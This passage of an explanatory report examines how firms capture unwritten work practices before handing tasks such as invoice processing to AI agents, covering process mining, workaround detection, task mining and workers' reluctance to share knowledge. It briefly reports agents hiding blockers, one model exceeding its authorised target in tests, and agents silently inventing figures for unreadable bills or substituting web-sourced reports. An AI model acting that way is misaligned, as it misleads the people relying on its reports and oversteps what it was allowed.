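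OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also describes a sensible way to choose between guessing and asking. The model fills routine gaps from context and asks when the answer could change the outcome. If nobody replies, it goes ahead on reasonable assumptions but waits for a person on consequential decisions. This works only if the agent can tell which decisions are consequential. An instruction to post an invoice to one budget looks routine and isn't vague, so an agent that has learned to question vague instructions would have no reason to question it.

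An agent can also run into an obstacle, or "blocker", and not report it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report on two of the company's newer models, has a section called "Blocker Deception".

In accounts payable, a delivery note might be missing. If the agent compares the invoice with the order alone and reports a match, it hides the cases that clerks used to phone the warehouse about. The head of accounts would then see fewer problem invoices and might take that as a sign of success.

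### Reports from companies using agents

Companies have published little first-hand detail about what their agents missed. Friesen (2026) reports in *The steps nobody thought to write down* that John Comacchio, who runs technology at the furniture maker Teknion, keeps finding undocumented work through trials of AI agents. This suggests that a trial can reveal unwritten practices if somebody is watching for them.

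BioIVT, which supplies biological samples for research, uses an agent called Ivy to prepare price quotes. LaRae Bennett, the company's senior director of digital strategy, told Salesforce that staff had to teach Ivy their shorthand, such as "T2" for type 2 diabetes. When a service representative changes one of Ivy's quotes, the company automatically records the correction and uses it to improve the agent. Bennett credits this feedback for an accuracy rate of 94%. Salesforce sells AI agents and benefits from publishing good results, so the figure deserves some caution.

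The BioIVT arrangement depends on a knowledgeable person reading the quote. An agent that pays invoices by itself may go months without a correction, because a payment charged to the wrong budget still reaches the supplier.

### Whether stronger models will work it out

One reasonable objection is that a stronger model would infer the missing practice. The models in the experiments are dated. OpenAI has replaced GPT-5.6 with GPT-6 Astra and then GPT-6.2, and GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 are older still. Newer models also seem much better at respecting limits. In an OpenAI test built around difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without the usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Some of the error rates above would probably be lower today.

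Models with higher general ability were not reliably better at handling missing information. GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna were the two best models on Huang and colleagues' complete tasks, but they came fourth and fifth on the incomplete ones. Their average success there was 17.0% and 13.6%, compared with 24.8% for V4 Flash. Giving credit for the questions asked did not change the order.

Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 solved 16.0% of the tasks without the notes on project conventions, fewer than DeepSeek-V3.2. With the notes it solved 42.8%, the highest score of any model they tried. It evidently had the ability to do many of these tasks but lacked the information. The notes helped Qwen3.6-Plus much less, raising its score from 26.0% to 27.5%.

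However capable an agent is, it cannot fill some gaps in its instructions by itself. Suppose two firms have identical procedures, records and invoices. One wants a certain supplier's bills charged to marketing and the other wants them charged to sales, but neither has written this down or received such a bill before. An agent that sees the same evidence in both firms has no basis for treating them differently, and if it guesses the same way in both, it will be wrong in one. A stronger agent may realise that it needs to ask, but someone still has to know the answer.

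The objection holds for only some practices, depending on where the knowledge is. An agent can infer some of it from general knowledge of how businesses work. It can find some in the company's records, if it has access and a reason to look. The rest exists only in people's heads, so the agent has to get it from them.

### The three invoice practices

Phoning the warehouse about a missing delivery note takes mostly general knowledge. A capable agent would notice that the note is missing and know that the warehouse can confirm whether the goods arrived. But the specification requires the agent to send every unmatched invoice to the head of accounts and gives it no way to contact the warehouse. Even if it were allowed to call, the agent would not know whether this firm accepts a spoken confirmation as proof of delivery.

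The rule for splitting invoices is at least partly in the records. An agent that looked through earlier entries could see which suppliers' invoices the clerks had split and in what proportions. However, nothing on a new invoice shows that it needs splitting, so the agent would have to check past entries for every invoice. It could also copy an old split after the reason for it no longer applied, since only the clerks or the budget holders may know that reason.

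The Thursday practice is the most at risk of being lost, because the dates in the accounting system don't show whether the delay is deliberate, and the agent's objective is to pay on time. An agent that never examined the dates would end the practice without noticing it. A more capable one might find the delay, mistake it for inefficiency, remove it, and report that as an improvement.

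## Finding variants in system records

The accounting system has the date of every payment the clerks made, whatever their reason for holding one supplier's invoices until Thursday. Process mining refers to techniques for reconstructing a process from such records and checking it against a description of how it should run. They work on an event log, a table of recorded steps, each with a case number, an activity name and a time.

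An event log is a sensible place to start preparing a handover. It covers every case in the system, including those nobody remembers, and analysing it takes little of the clerks' time. But the analyst has to make several choices that affect which practices the analysis reveals.

### Choosing the case and building the log

The analyst first decides what counts as one case. For the firm with 10,000 invoices, a case could be an invoice, which is the obvious choice, or a purchase order. If a supplier delivers an order in three instalments and bills each one separately, counting by invoice gives three ordinary cases, while counting by purchase order gives one unusual case with three receipts and three payments. Someone looking for unwritten practices should probably try both.

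Next, an analyst has to collect the steps, which large systems seldom keep in one place. *Putting the SWORD to the Test* (van der Waal, van de Weerd and colleagues, 2025) describes a study at University Medical Center Utrecht, a Dutch hospital whose patient system has 386 tables. The researchers asked a data manager which tables to use, but extracting and preparing the data still took up most of the study's time. If a system has no case number, an analyst can group events that are close together in time, or treat everything between logging in and logging out as one case.

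A log can also include the supplier, the amount and who performed each step. These columns are optional but worth extracting, because some practices are visible only when the analyst compares people or suppliers.

### Six invoices

Suppose the firm's log contains the six invoices below. The analyst has the right-hand column and the time of each step, but not the middle column.

| Invoice | What the clerk did | Steps in the log |
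|---|---|---|
| 1 | Followed the procedure | receive, match, approve, post, pay |
| 2 | Held the invoice until Thursday | receive, match, approve, post, pay |
| 3 | Phoned the warehouse about a missing delivery note | receive, match, approve, post, pay |
| 4 | Split the cost between two budgets | receive, match, approve, post, post, pay |
| 5 | Posted the invoice before anyone approved it | receive, match, post, approve, pay |
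| 6 | Either skipped the match or did not record it | receive, approve, post, pay |

Most analysts begin by listing the variants, and this log has four. The list shows the split invoice but groups the Thursday invoice and the phone call with the ordinary invoice.

The analyst can then draw a directly-follows graph, which has an arrow from each step to every step that came immediately after it in some case. Each arrow is labelled with the number of times that happened. In this log, receipt leads to a match five times and straight to approval once.

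Such graphs are easy to misread. This one has an arrow from receipt to approval, which comes from invoice 6, and an arrow from approval to payment, which comes from invoice 5. No invoice in the log followed one arrow and then the other, but a reader who did would conclude that the firm pays some invoices without matching or posting them.

A discovery algorithm goes further and builds a process model, which shows the steps that are compulsory, those that are optional, and those that can repeat or change places. Free software can do all of this. *Navigating Process Mining* (Kovács and Jlidi, 2024) uses a log of 150,370 traffic fines to show how to load a log, list the first and last steps, count the variants and run several discovery algorithms with pm4py, a Python library. The list of last steps is a quick way to spot cases that may be unfinished. In this log, 20,755 fines have no recorded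 step after the authority sent them out.

### Checking cases against the procedure

Conformance checking compares recorded cases with a model of how the process should run. *Fitness* measures how well the model can reproduce the cases. One way to calculate it is to line up the steps in the log with the steps in the model. Each position in this alignment is a move. A move matches if the log and the model have the same step there, and doesn't match if the log has a step that the model does not allow at that point or lacks a step that the model requires. *Business Process Variant Analysis* (Taymouri, La Rosa and colleagues, 2019) describes the simplest version, in which fitness is the number of matching moves divided by the total number of moves.

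Here are the results when the model is the firm's five-step procedure:

| Invoice | Matching moves | All moves | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 5 each | 5 each | 1.00 |
| 4 (split) | 5 | 6 | 0.83 |
| 5 (posted before approval) | 4 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 6 (no match recorded) | 4 | 5 | 0.80 |

One mistake counts as two moves against invoice 5, because the approval is missing from its proper place and then appears as an extra step after posting. The six invoices average 0.88.

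The scores measure how far each case departs from the model, not how serious the departure is, but a manager could easily misread them as showing that the process is 88% compliant. The Thursday invoice and the phone call both get a perfect score, while the split invoice loses marks even though splitting may be what the firm wants.

The result also depends on the method. Fasolino (2026), in *Process Mining of Patient Flow in an Emergency Department*, used token-based replay, in which counters called tokens pass through the model. Each step consumes a token from the position before it and produces one in the position after it. If a step has no token to consume, the software adds one and counts it as missing. Any token left over at the end counts as remaining. Fitness is then:

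½ × (1 − missing / consumed) + ½ × (1 − remaining / produced)

For invoice 5, the replay consumes six tokens and produces six, with one missing and one remaining. This gives a fitness of 0.83, whereas alignment gives 0.67. Fitness scores from different tools are comparable only if the tools calculate them the same way.

An analyst can always raise fitness by loosening the model. Suppose the new model makes the match optional, lets approval come before or after posting, and allows one posting or two in a row. All six invoices now fit perfectly. But the model allows 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 sequences, and only four of them occur in the log. In one of the other four, a clerk posts an unmatched invoice twice before anyone approves it.

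*Precision*, the extent to which a model allows only behaviour that the log contains, measures this fault. If the analyst counts whole sequences, the strict procedure has a precision of 1 and the loose model 4/8, or 0.5. Most software uses finer measures based on the same principle. A loose model would be a dangerous basis for an agent specification because it permits combinations of steps that the clerks never used.

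Precision varies with the discovery algorithm as well as the process. On the traffic fines, Kovács and Jlidi got a precision of 0.58 with the Inductive Miner algorithm and 1.0 with the Heuristic Miner. But they do not compare the models' fitness, and a model that contained only the most common variant would also score 1.0.

Many firms have a few strict rules rather than a complete model, and an analyst can check cases against those rules directly. *Guiding the generation of counterfactual explanations through temporal background knowledge* (Buliga, Di Francescomarino and colleagues, 2024) scores a case by the share of rules it satisfies. The invoice firm might have two rules. Staff must approve an invoice before posting it and match it before paying it. The split invoice satisfies both rules and scores 1, while invoices 5 and 6 each break one and score 0.5. For a handover, this is often more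 useful than comparing whole sequences because it separates harmless variety from possible breaches.

Either check needs a reliable statement of what should happen. *Using process mining for workarounds analysis in context* (2023), a study of a small or medium-sized company, found that incomplete official models made it harder to detect workarounds. It also concluded that people must interpret the results.

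### How much processes differ

Some processes have a handful of common variants, while others almost never run the same way twice. In *Towards Quantifying Privacy in Process Mining*, Rafiei and van der Aalst (2020) counted the variants in two public logs, one of hospital patients with sepsis and one of loan applications at a Dutch financial institution. The table also covers building permits (Buliga and colleagues), traffic fines (Kovács and Jlidi) and an emergency department (Fasolino).

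| Process | Cases | Variants | Cases per variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building permits | 753 | 752 | 1.0 |
| Sepsis patients | 1,050 | 845 | 1.2 |
| Emergency department visits | 1,754 | 884 | 2.0 |
| Loan applications | 31,509 | 102 | 309 |
| Traffic fines | 150,370 | 231 | 651 |

The most common variant among the traffic fines has five steps and accounts for 56,482 cases, or 37.6% of the total, although Kovács and Jlidi report 2.8%. In the emergency department, the most common variant accounts for only 75 visits, or 4.3%, and it takes 519 variants to cover 80% of visits.

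The number of variants affects how someone should write an agent specification. An experienced loan officer could explain each variant in a list of 102. But when 753 cases produce 752 variants, a list of sequences is useless as an instruction, and the specification would have to rely on goals and rules.

But a log can contain many variants even when staff work in similar ways. Three of the ten most common variants in the emergency department differ only in whether staff checked the patient's vital signs once, twice or three times. Treating repeated checks as one step would merge these three into a single variant with at least 165 visits, or 9.4%. Fasolino had already merged events with identical times, such as several drugs given at once, which reduced the log from 25,115 events to 16,826. Variant counts depend on such choices, so counts from different logs are only roughly comparable. There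 may still be much to discover when the count is low, since three of the six invoices above share a variant and two of those three involve an unwritten practice.

Fasolino goes further and concludes that the emergency department has no standard process, citing the fitness of 1.0 and precision of 0.71 of a model that the Inductive Miner built from the log. These scores do not support that conclusion, and the perfect fit is unsurprising because the model was tested on the same visits it was built from. Only a comparison with the department's written procedures, if it has any, could establish whether staff depart from them.

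### Estimating what the log has missed

A log contains only a sample of the possible variants, so next year's cases may follow some that nobody has seen. Ecologists have a similar problem when they catch some of the insects in a forest and want to know how many species they missed. *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (Imenkamp, Kabierski and colleagues, 2025) applies ecologists' formulas to event data.

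The main clue is the number of rare variants. If nearly every variant in the log has occurred many times, few are likely to be missing. If many have occurred only once, there are probably others that have not occurred yet. A formula called Chao1 turns this into an estimate. Let f1 be the number of variants seen exactly once and f2 the number seen exactly twice. Then:

estimated total = variants seen + f1² / (2 × f2)

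Suppose 1,000 invoices contain 60 variants, of which 30 occurred once and 10 occurred twice. Chao1 adds 30² / (2 × 10) = 45, for a total of 105. The log therefore contains 60 of about 105 variants, so its *completeness* is 57%.

*Coverage* is the estimated share of future cases that will follow a variant already seen. A good approximation is 1 − f1/n, where f1 is the number of cases whose variant appears only once and n is the total number of cases. Here, 30 of the 1,000 invoices have a variant that no other invoice shares, so coverage is 1 − 30/1,000, or 97%. Each of those 30 would have had a new variant if it had arrived last, so about 3% of the next invoices should have one too. Imenkamp and colleagues use a longer formula with a small correction, which also gives 97%.

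Coverage of 97% means that an agent with instructions for all 60 variants would recognise the sequence of steps in most invoices. In a firm with 40 invoices a day, it would still encounter an unfamiliar sequence slightly more than once a day. Completeness of 57% means that the list is far from finished, with about 45 variants missing. Together, the missing variants account for 3% of cases, so a typical one would occur six or seven times among 10,000 invoices. A variant that rare would not affect an average, but it could still cause an expensive mistake. The specification therefore needs a rule for unfamiliar cases, however long the list is.

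Coverage is lower for the building permits. With 752 variants in 753 cases, two cases shared a variant and the other 751 were unique. Coverage is therefore 1 − 751/753, or about 0.3%, so almost every new permit would follow a new sequence. Chao1 estimates roughly 283,000 variants. Analysts shouldn't take that figure literally, but it is a clear sign that whole sequences are the wrong thing to count. They could instead count activities or pairs of consecutive steps, both of which repeat far more often. *Addressing the Log Representativeness Problem using Species Discovery (Extended Abstract)* (2024) argues that whether a log is representative depends on the question the analyst wants to answer.

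Imenkamp and colleagues describe several situations in which the estimates fail:

- Recording errors that occur only once look like rare variants. If 10 of the 30 single invoices above were typing mistakes in otherwise ordinary cases, the estimated total would fall from 105 to 70.
- The process may change, so that some old variants never return and new ones appear.
- A small log may happen to contain no variant that occurred only once. The formulas then give 100% for both completeness and coverage.
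- The number of possible variants may have no limit, for example when staff can repeat a step indefinitely.

Chao1 also gives only a lower bound, so the true total may be well above 105 even without these problems. Coverage applies only to what the system records, so an invoice can follow a familiar variant and still need a phone call that the agent has no information about.

*SpeciAL4PM* (Kabierski, Imenkamp and colleagues, 2024) provides free software that calculates completeness and coverage from an uploaded log. The software also estimates how many more cases the log would need to reach a chosen level of completeness.

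### Searching logs for workarounds

An analyst can also look for workarounds without having a model of the official process. SWORD, short for Semi-automated WORkaround Detection, is a framework that ranks cases by how unusual they are so that an expert can explain the strangest ones. Van der Waal, Beerepoot and colleagues introduced it in *The SWORD is Mightier than the Interview*, with 22 patterns that may indicate a workaround. They took 16 from earlier research and added 6 after analysing 81 workarounds from five healthcare organisations. The patterns include a step repeated immediately, one person doing work that two should share, and a long delay between an event and its entry in the system.

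Thirteen of the patterns require no prior knowledge of the process. For most of these, the software calculates an average over all cases and measures how many standard deviations each case is from it. In Utrecht's emergency department, for example, patients waited an average of 36 minutes to see a doctor, with a standard deviation of 101 minutes. In the highest-ranked visits, the recorded wait averaged 71 hours, about 42 standard deviations above the overall average.

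Van der Waal and colleagues tested the framework on one week of records from two departments in Utrecht: 341 emergency visits and 31 stays on a ward for stroke and similar conditions. They had the data to use nine patterns. They then showed the most unusual cases to one doctor from each department in a 90-minute interview. The doctors recognised 11 types of workaround, seven in the emergency department and four on the ward. Earlier studies that relied on interviews and observation each took 20 to 30 hours of experts' time.

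Some emergency visits, for example, had no record of a nurse seeing the patient. The doctor explained that the hospital had difficulty registering new patients at weekends, except in the emergency department. Staff therefore registered some patients there just to get them a patient number, then sent them straight to a ward.

Other visits seemed to last more than three days. The system would not discharge a patient until nurses had entered certain checks, even irrelevant ones. On busy days the nurses sent patients home anyway and moved their records to a list for people who were elsewhere in the hospital, with the label "administrative". They entered the checks later.

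This is good evidence that a log and a short interview can uncover workarounds the analysts did not know to look for, but weaker evidence about how many they would find. Nobody observed the same two departments to see what the method had missed, and the doctors found it harder to judge steps that only other staff performed. The ranking also favoured unusually long delays over unusually short ones, because a delay can't be less than zero but has no upper limit.

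A more basic problem is that unusual cases and unwritten practices are different things. Van der Waal and colleagues point out that a successful workaround can become more common than the official procedure. If most clerks post invoices before approval, the few who wait for approval will look unusual in the records.

A regular practice can also differ too little from the average to stand out. Suppose the firm pays invoices after four days on average, with a standard deviation of two days, and the invoices it pays only on Thursdays take six. Each is one standard deviation from the average, so none would come near the top of a ranking of 10,000. The analyst is more likely to find the practice with software that divides a log into groups and looks for differences between them, a type of comparison that Taymouri and colleagues survey. If the log were grouped by supplier, the payment dates would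 show that the firm pays one supplier's invoices only on Thursdays.

*Forging the LongSWORD* (Lohr, Bartelheimer and colleagues, 2024) later extended SWORD from hospitals to two industrial firms and added patterns that span several cases. These could help find practices such as batching, where each case looks normal by itself. *SWORD Extractor* (van der Waal, van de Weerd and Reijers) presents a tool that helps users with little technical experience find suspicious cases in a log.

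Analysts can also use logs to follow up on what people have already described. *Seeing the Signs of Workarounds* (2021) combined interviews, observation and process mining to detect and analyse eight workarounds in a Dutch hospital. Once an analyst knows what a workaround looks like in the records, counting it takes little effort and can continue after the handover.

### Rare cases that analysts delete

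Analysts often remove rare variants and implausible cases before drawing a model, to make the diagram readable. This is reasonable for describing the typical case, but it can remove the evidence needed to find exceptions and workarounds.

Fasolino removed 49 visits with fewer than four events as probable logging errors, another 6 that lasted less than 30 minutes, and 11 that lasted more than 48 hours. Together they make up only 3.6% of the log. But in Utrecht, the 48-hour limit would have removed the visits that led to the discharge workaround, and the four-event minimum might have removed the weekend patients who never visited the department. Fasolino reports every filter and the number of cases it removed, so readers can at least question them.

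Privacy protection can do far more damage. Because so many sequences are unique, someone who knows part of a patient's treatment may be able to identify the patient in a log. To prevent this, Rafiei and van der Aalst altered a sepsis log so that every partial sequence of up to six steps matched at least 20, 40 or 60 cases. The log still had 1,050 patients afterwards, but its 845 variants had fallen to 34, 33 and 18 respectively. A consultant who received only the protected version would see a tidy process and could not recover the missing variants. If the analyst needs rare cases, the firm may have to keep the full log on its own computers and restrict who can see it.

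Filtering also invalidates the estimate of what is missing from the log. If the analyst in the earlier example deletes the 30 variants that occurred once, f1 becomes zero, and the formulas imply that the remaining 30 variants are the complete set. The estimate should therefore come before any filtering.

### Statistics that language models invent

Process-mining companies such as Celonis, SAP Signavio and Apromore have added assistants that answer questions about a log in ordinary language. *PMAx* (Antonov, Kourani and colleagues, 2026) warns that a language model may make up figures when asked directly to list the variants or calculate how long cases take. The paper cites earlier work for this and does not measure how often it happens.

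The researchers' remedy is to have one AI agent write a program that calculates the figures and another explain the results. The program runs on the firm's own computer, and the model receives a description of the log's columns instead of the full log. The researchers tested this with GPT-5.4, since superseded, on five questions about the loan applications. They checked the programs by hand and found them correct.

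Newer models may well invent fewer figures, but it is still worth asking for the program. Even a program without errors can filter out every rare invoice, and having the program lets someone else repeat the calculation and see which cases it left out.

### Skipped steps and unrecorded steps

The log shows no matching step for invoice 6. The clerk may never have compared the invoice with the purchase order, or may have compared them on paper without clicking the button. Sommers, Sidorova and van Dongen (2025), in *A Ground Truth Approach for Assessing Process Mining Techniques*, explain that a skipped step and an unrecorded one leave the same gap, so no calculation on the log alone can distinguish them.

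The researchers ran into this problem with records from a factory owned by the manufacturer Omron. The process owners had supplied a model of how the work should run, and the software found deviations from it. But a deviation might mean that an operator was doing two jobs at once, that someone had temporarily changed roles, or that the system had recorded the wrong time. Finding out which would have taken a great deal of the staff's time, so the researchers instead built artificial processes in which they knew the cause of every deviation. Such processes are good for testing software, but they can't be used to find out what happened to a particular invoice.

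Mistaking an unrecorded step for a skipped one can do harm in a handover. If clerks always match invoices but sometimes forget to record it, an analyst who trusts the log may tell the agent that matching is optional. The firm would then lose a check its staff had always performed. Van der Waal and colleagues describe nurses at a urology clinic who confirm each drug and dose aloud with a colleague but don't register the check because doing so takes too long. In the log, they look the same as nurses who skip the check.

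A recorded step can also mislead. Fasolino's log records triage exactly one second after arrival for all 1,754 patients. The system probably writes both entries together, in which case the log doesn't show how long patients waited for triage.

Some analysts repair a log before using it. *Towards Knowledge-Centric Process Mining* (2023) started with the unedited sepsis log, which had a fitness of 0.794 and a precision of 0.573. It removed steps that medical knowledge ruled out and added unrecorded steps that the other events implied. Adding a step is safe if the case could not have continued without it, but adding one that staff could have skipped erases any evidence that they skipped it.

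Some of these errors are signs of a workaround. The University of Göttingen's *New publication in BISE* reports that Bartelheimer and colleagues examined 13 workarounds in four organisations and identified three kinds of mismatch that workarounds cause between an event log and what people did. An analyst who corrects every odd entry may therefore delete evidence of an unwritten practice. It is better to keep the original log, mark the doubtful entries and ask the people who made them.

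Work done outside the system leaves no entry in its records. Nurses in Utrecht sometimes phone the pharmacy to ask whether a prescription has arrived instead of looking it up, and the hospital's data contains neither the call nor the check. Van der Waal and colleagues knew about the calls only from interviews. The invoice clerks' calls to the warehouse also go unrecorded. At most, the log has a longer gap than usual between receiving an invoice and matching it, and a clerk's lunch break could cause the same gap.

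## Recording work on screen

A clerk may open an invoice and a delivery note side by side, see that they agree, and close both. The accounting system has no entry for that check. It also has no entry for a budget code that the clerk copied from an email, or for a private spreadsheet the clerk consulted on the way. Task mining tries to recover such work by finding routines in recordings of clicks, keystrokes and screens. Here is what it might add for the three unwritten practices in the firm with 10,000 invoices:

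| Practice | In the accounting system | In a screen recording |
|---|---|---|
| Holding one supplier's invoices until Thursday | A later payment date | The clerk opens the invoice on Monday and moves it to a folder, so the delay looks deliberate |
| Phoning the warehouse | At most, a longer gap before matching | The clerk searches for a delivery note, then stops clicking for a few minutes |
| Splitting between two budgets | Two entries instead of one | The clerk looks up the proportions in a private spreadsheet |

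The recording still wouldn't contain the reason for any of these. It also covers only the days when the recorder is running, whereas an event log may go back years. The firm handles about 200 invoices a week, so a practice that affects one invoice in a hundred would appear about twice in a week's recording. One that affects one in a thousand would have an 82% chance of not appearing.

### From clicks to routines

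Leno, Augusto and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Executable Routine Specifications From User Interaction Logs*, give a sample recording in which someone copies students' details from a spreadsheet into a web form. This is how the first student's entry ends:

| Time | Action | Place | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19:07:52 | Copy cell | Spreadsheet | Germany |
| 19:07:57 | Paste | Form, country of residence | Germany |
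| 19:08:02 | Edit field | Form, student status | Domestic |
| 19:08:05 | Edit field | Form, student status | International |
| 19:08:08 | Click button | Form | Submit |

The worker takes 24 actions to enter one student and 25 to enter the next. An analyst has to clean the recorded actions, split them into separate tasks, find the routines that repeat, and label them.

Cleaning the recording removes slips. For example, while entering the second student, who lives in Australia, the worker copies "Germany" again by mistake before copying the right cell. The worker also changes the first student from "Domestic" to "International" but leaves the second as "Domestic". That change may reflect a rule, though it could look like another slip. Two students are too few to establish whether the rule concerns residence or something else the worker knows about them.

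Splitting the recording into tasks is hard because pauses don't reliably show where a task ends. The sample has a gap of almost five minutes in the middle of the first student's details and only four seconds between the two students. Leno and colleagues instead look for sequences of actions that recur and treat each occurrence as one run of a task. They then search these runs for common routines, allowing for stray actions between the steps.

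For each routine, the software looks for rules that turn what the worker read into what the worker typed, such as dropping the country code from a phone number. If it can find a rule for every step, it writes a script that robotic process automation software can run. Finally, it merges routines that have the same effect. For example, the worker enters the first student's name before the date of birth and the second student's name after it, but the order makes no difference to the finished form.

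In tests, the method found routines that the researchers knew were in a recording, as well as routines in real recordings that users agreed a program could take over. But it handles only spreadsheets and web browsers. Because it searches for frequent patterns, it will also tend to miss the rare exceptions that matter most in a handover. It produces a script that can repeat the steps, but no record of what they are for.

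### Labelling by language models

A language model can describe a recording in ordinary words. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded people's actions and took a screenshot at each one. They merged consecutive keystrokes and scrolls, which reduced the average recording from 5,831 actions to 981. Their software then split the recording wherever the screen image changed sharply, for example when someone switched from a browser to a code editor.

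This produced too many pieces, since zooming in on a page also changes the picture. So the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, join neighbouring pieces that served the same goal. Widening a column, making a heading bold and adding borders became one step, "apply formatting to data sheet". The model labelled the smallest steps first, then summarised them into larger ones, up to the whole task, so an analyst can choose how much detail to read.

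Unlike pattern-finding, this approach can describe something a clerk did only once. But a wrong label is easy to miss when it reads fluently. The researchers had the same model check whether each label fitted the recorded actions and whether each step was distinct from its neighbours. For the human recordings, the average scores were 92.8% for fit and 83.8% for distinctness. A model's check of its own labels is weak evidence, so the researchers also checked by hand. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.637 for fit and 0.781 for distinctness, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

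When an AI agent departed from its instructions, the label often just restated the instructions. In one recording the agent made up the data for five receipts, and the label described a script that extracted data from them. This fault matters more for a handover than those averages suggest. If the same thing happened with a clerk who approves invoices without matching them, the label might read "match and approve invoice", and the analyst would end up with the written procedure instead of a description of the actual work. It would probably help to keep the procedure out of the model's prompt and to have the clerk check the labels against the recording.

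### The same tasks done by people and by agents

Wang and colleagues built this method to compare people with AI agents. They chose 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They estimate that these skills bear on 71.9% of the daily work in 287 American occupations. They hired 48 freelancers with relevant experience, three for each task, and let them use any software they liked. Four agent set-ups did the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source agent OpenHands running on either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.

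People and agents shared 83.0% of their broad steps and almost always did them in the same order. But people carried out the steps in programs such as Excel and PowerPoint, while the agents wrote code for nearly everything, including slides and logos. When the researchers compared finer steps, the agents matched 34.9% of those in which people had also used code but only 7.1% of the others. A specification for such an agent therefore needs to give the steps and what each should produce, because a list of a clerk's clicks would be of little use to it.

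The agents were much faster and cheaper than the freelancers. On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88.3% less time. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, compared with $0.94 for OpenHands on GPT-4o and $2.39 on Claude Sonnet 4. But the agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5% lower. One agent could not read some scanned bills, so it invented plausible figures and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. Another had trouble with the company reports it was given and searched the web for reports instead.

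The freelancers had habits that were not in their instructions. Many checked their results partway through, and they often reread the task. For a company's landing page, two thirds of the designers made a version that also worked on phones and tablets, although nobody had asked for one. Every agent produced a page for laptops only. Wang and colleagues suggest that the designers knew from experience that employers usually want the other screen sizes.

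Three designers did the task, so two thirds is two people. The third designer left the feature out, so the recordings do not show whether it was a requirement or a preference, and an analyst would have to ask a client. Someone who watched only the third designer would not have known to ask, which is a reason to record several people doing the same task.

Recordings can also contain less human practice than an analyst expects. About a quarter of the freelancers' workflows involved AI tools. Most of these freelancers used AI for a single step, and their workflows aligned 76.8% with those of people who worked without it. For those who handed AI the whole task, the figure was 40.3%, and much of their work was reviewing and debugging its output. If an office's clerks already hand whole tasks to AI, recordings will show them supervising a chatbot, with few signs of how they used to make decisions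 themselves.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 several times, so the success rates and the trouble with scanned bills are weak evidence of how well current agents work. A current agent might well make a landing page fit a phone without being told, because web designers generally do this.

### When a human example helps the agent

The researchers also gave an agent the workflow they had derived from a human recording. For the scanned bills, the agent copied the human approach and got the right answer. It opened the bills one at a time, wrote down the figures and combined them at the end.

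It did not work for a data analysis task in which Manus had failed to find the right files in the folders. The agent could probably already work out the steps but not carry them out. When a person collected the files, Manus finished the analysis correctly, and the job took 68.7% less time than when a person worked alone.

These are single examples, so they can only suggest that a human workflow helps an agent that lacks an approach and does little for one that lacks a skill. The invoice firm's agent would instead lack a local fact. A recording should help if it captures that fact, much as notes on unstated conventions helped the coding agents that Jiang and colleagues studied. Whether it captures the fact depends partly on the clerks.

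### Why workers might hold back

Staff who know that a recording will train their replacement have a reason to leave things out of it. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) tested how much this matters with 1,039 full-time American workers. Everyone watched a two-minute video about what AI can do in an office. For a randomly chosen half, the video also explained that AI systems can learn these skills from recordings of people at work.

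Those who heard the explanation scored 35% higher on an index of unwillingness to share what they knew. The index covered recorded demonstrations, written documentation, extra monitoring, personal messages and personal AI prompts. The same group also more often expected to slow down or avoid monitored systems if their employer was watching, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Around 60% of the workers had work-related information in personal messages, and a similar share had it in personal AI accounts. A recorder that runs only on company software would miss all of it, even if nobody were hiding anything.

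Most of these answers are stated intentions. When the researchers asked to use people's survey responses to train an AI system, the explanation reduced willingness by only about 3%. A later version of the paper, from March 2026, tested whether people would turn down money, which is stronger evidence. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, the researchers offered 971 participants a $10 bonus for their past survey data. Of those who had learned how AI systems use such data, 41% refused, compared with 25% of the others. Still, the participants were deciding whether to sell survey answers, and a clerk with a salary at stake could be more guarded or more afraid to refuse.

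### A model of who owns the recording

Cullen and colleagues use a simple model to explain why holding back can be rational. In the first period, workers' recorded knowledge trains an AI system that belongs to the firm. In the second, firm and worker bargain over pay, and if they cannot agree, the firm falls back on the AI. Let θ be what the worker produces, α what the AI would produce in the worker's place, and γ the share of the difference that the worker can bargain for. Then:

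second-period wage = γ × (θ − α), or zero if α is larger than θ

Suppose a clerk produces 100 and can bargain for half of whatever they produce beyond what an AI could. Without AI, the wage is 50. If a full recording trains an AI that produces 60, the wage falls to 20. A clerk who hides enough of the work that the AI produces only 30 gets 35. Hiding takes effort, but the clerk is better off if the extra 15 is worth more to them than that effort.

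Hiding knowledge can also leave the firm worse off than if it had never tried to build the AI, because people produce less while they hide what they know. An honest recording does its maker little further harm once colleagues have taught the AI most of what it needs, but it matters more when everyone else is holding back, so withholding can spread through an office.

About 70% of the workers who had seen the explanation liked the idea of owning their work data and selling it individually. In the model, selling individually can backfire. Suppose two clerks know the same things, and either one's recording is enough to train the AI that produces 60. If one refuses to sell, the firm still has the other's recording, so each clerk's wage is 20 again. If they own the recordings jointly and bargain together, the firm has no AI if they refuse, and each can get at least 50.

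The result depends on how much the workers' knowledge overlaps. A clerk who is the only person who knows why a supplier waits until Thursday should have a stronger bargaining position. The model also leaves out disagreements among the workers, which a real joint agreement would have to settle.

### Sharing with colleagues and sharing with AI

Some reluctance to share has nothing to do with AI. To separate this from reluctance about AI, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, had 61 professionals in management, sales, marketing and human resources do a simulated task from their own field. One task was to handle an employee's private complaint about a manager. Participants wrote down their decision and reasoning, then explained themselves to two simulated colleagues. A language model turned their answers into a reusable description of their skill, which they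 could correct. They then decided whether the organisation could keep the description for use by other professionals (a random half of participants) or by AI systems (the rest).

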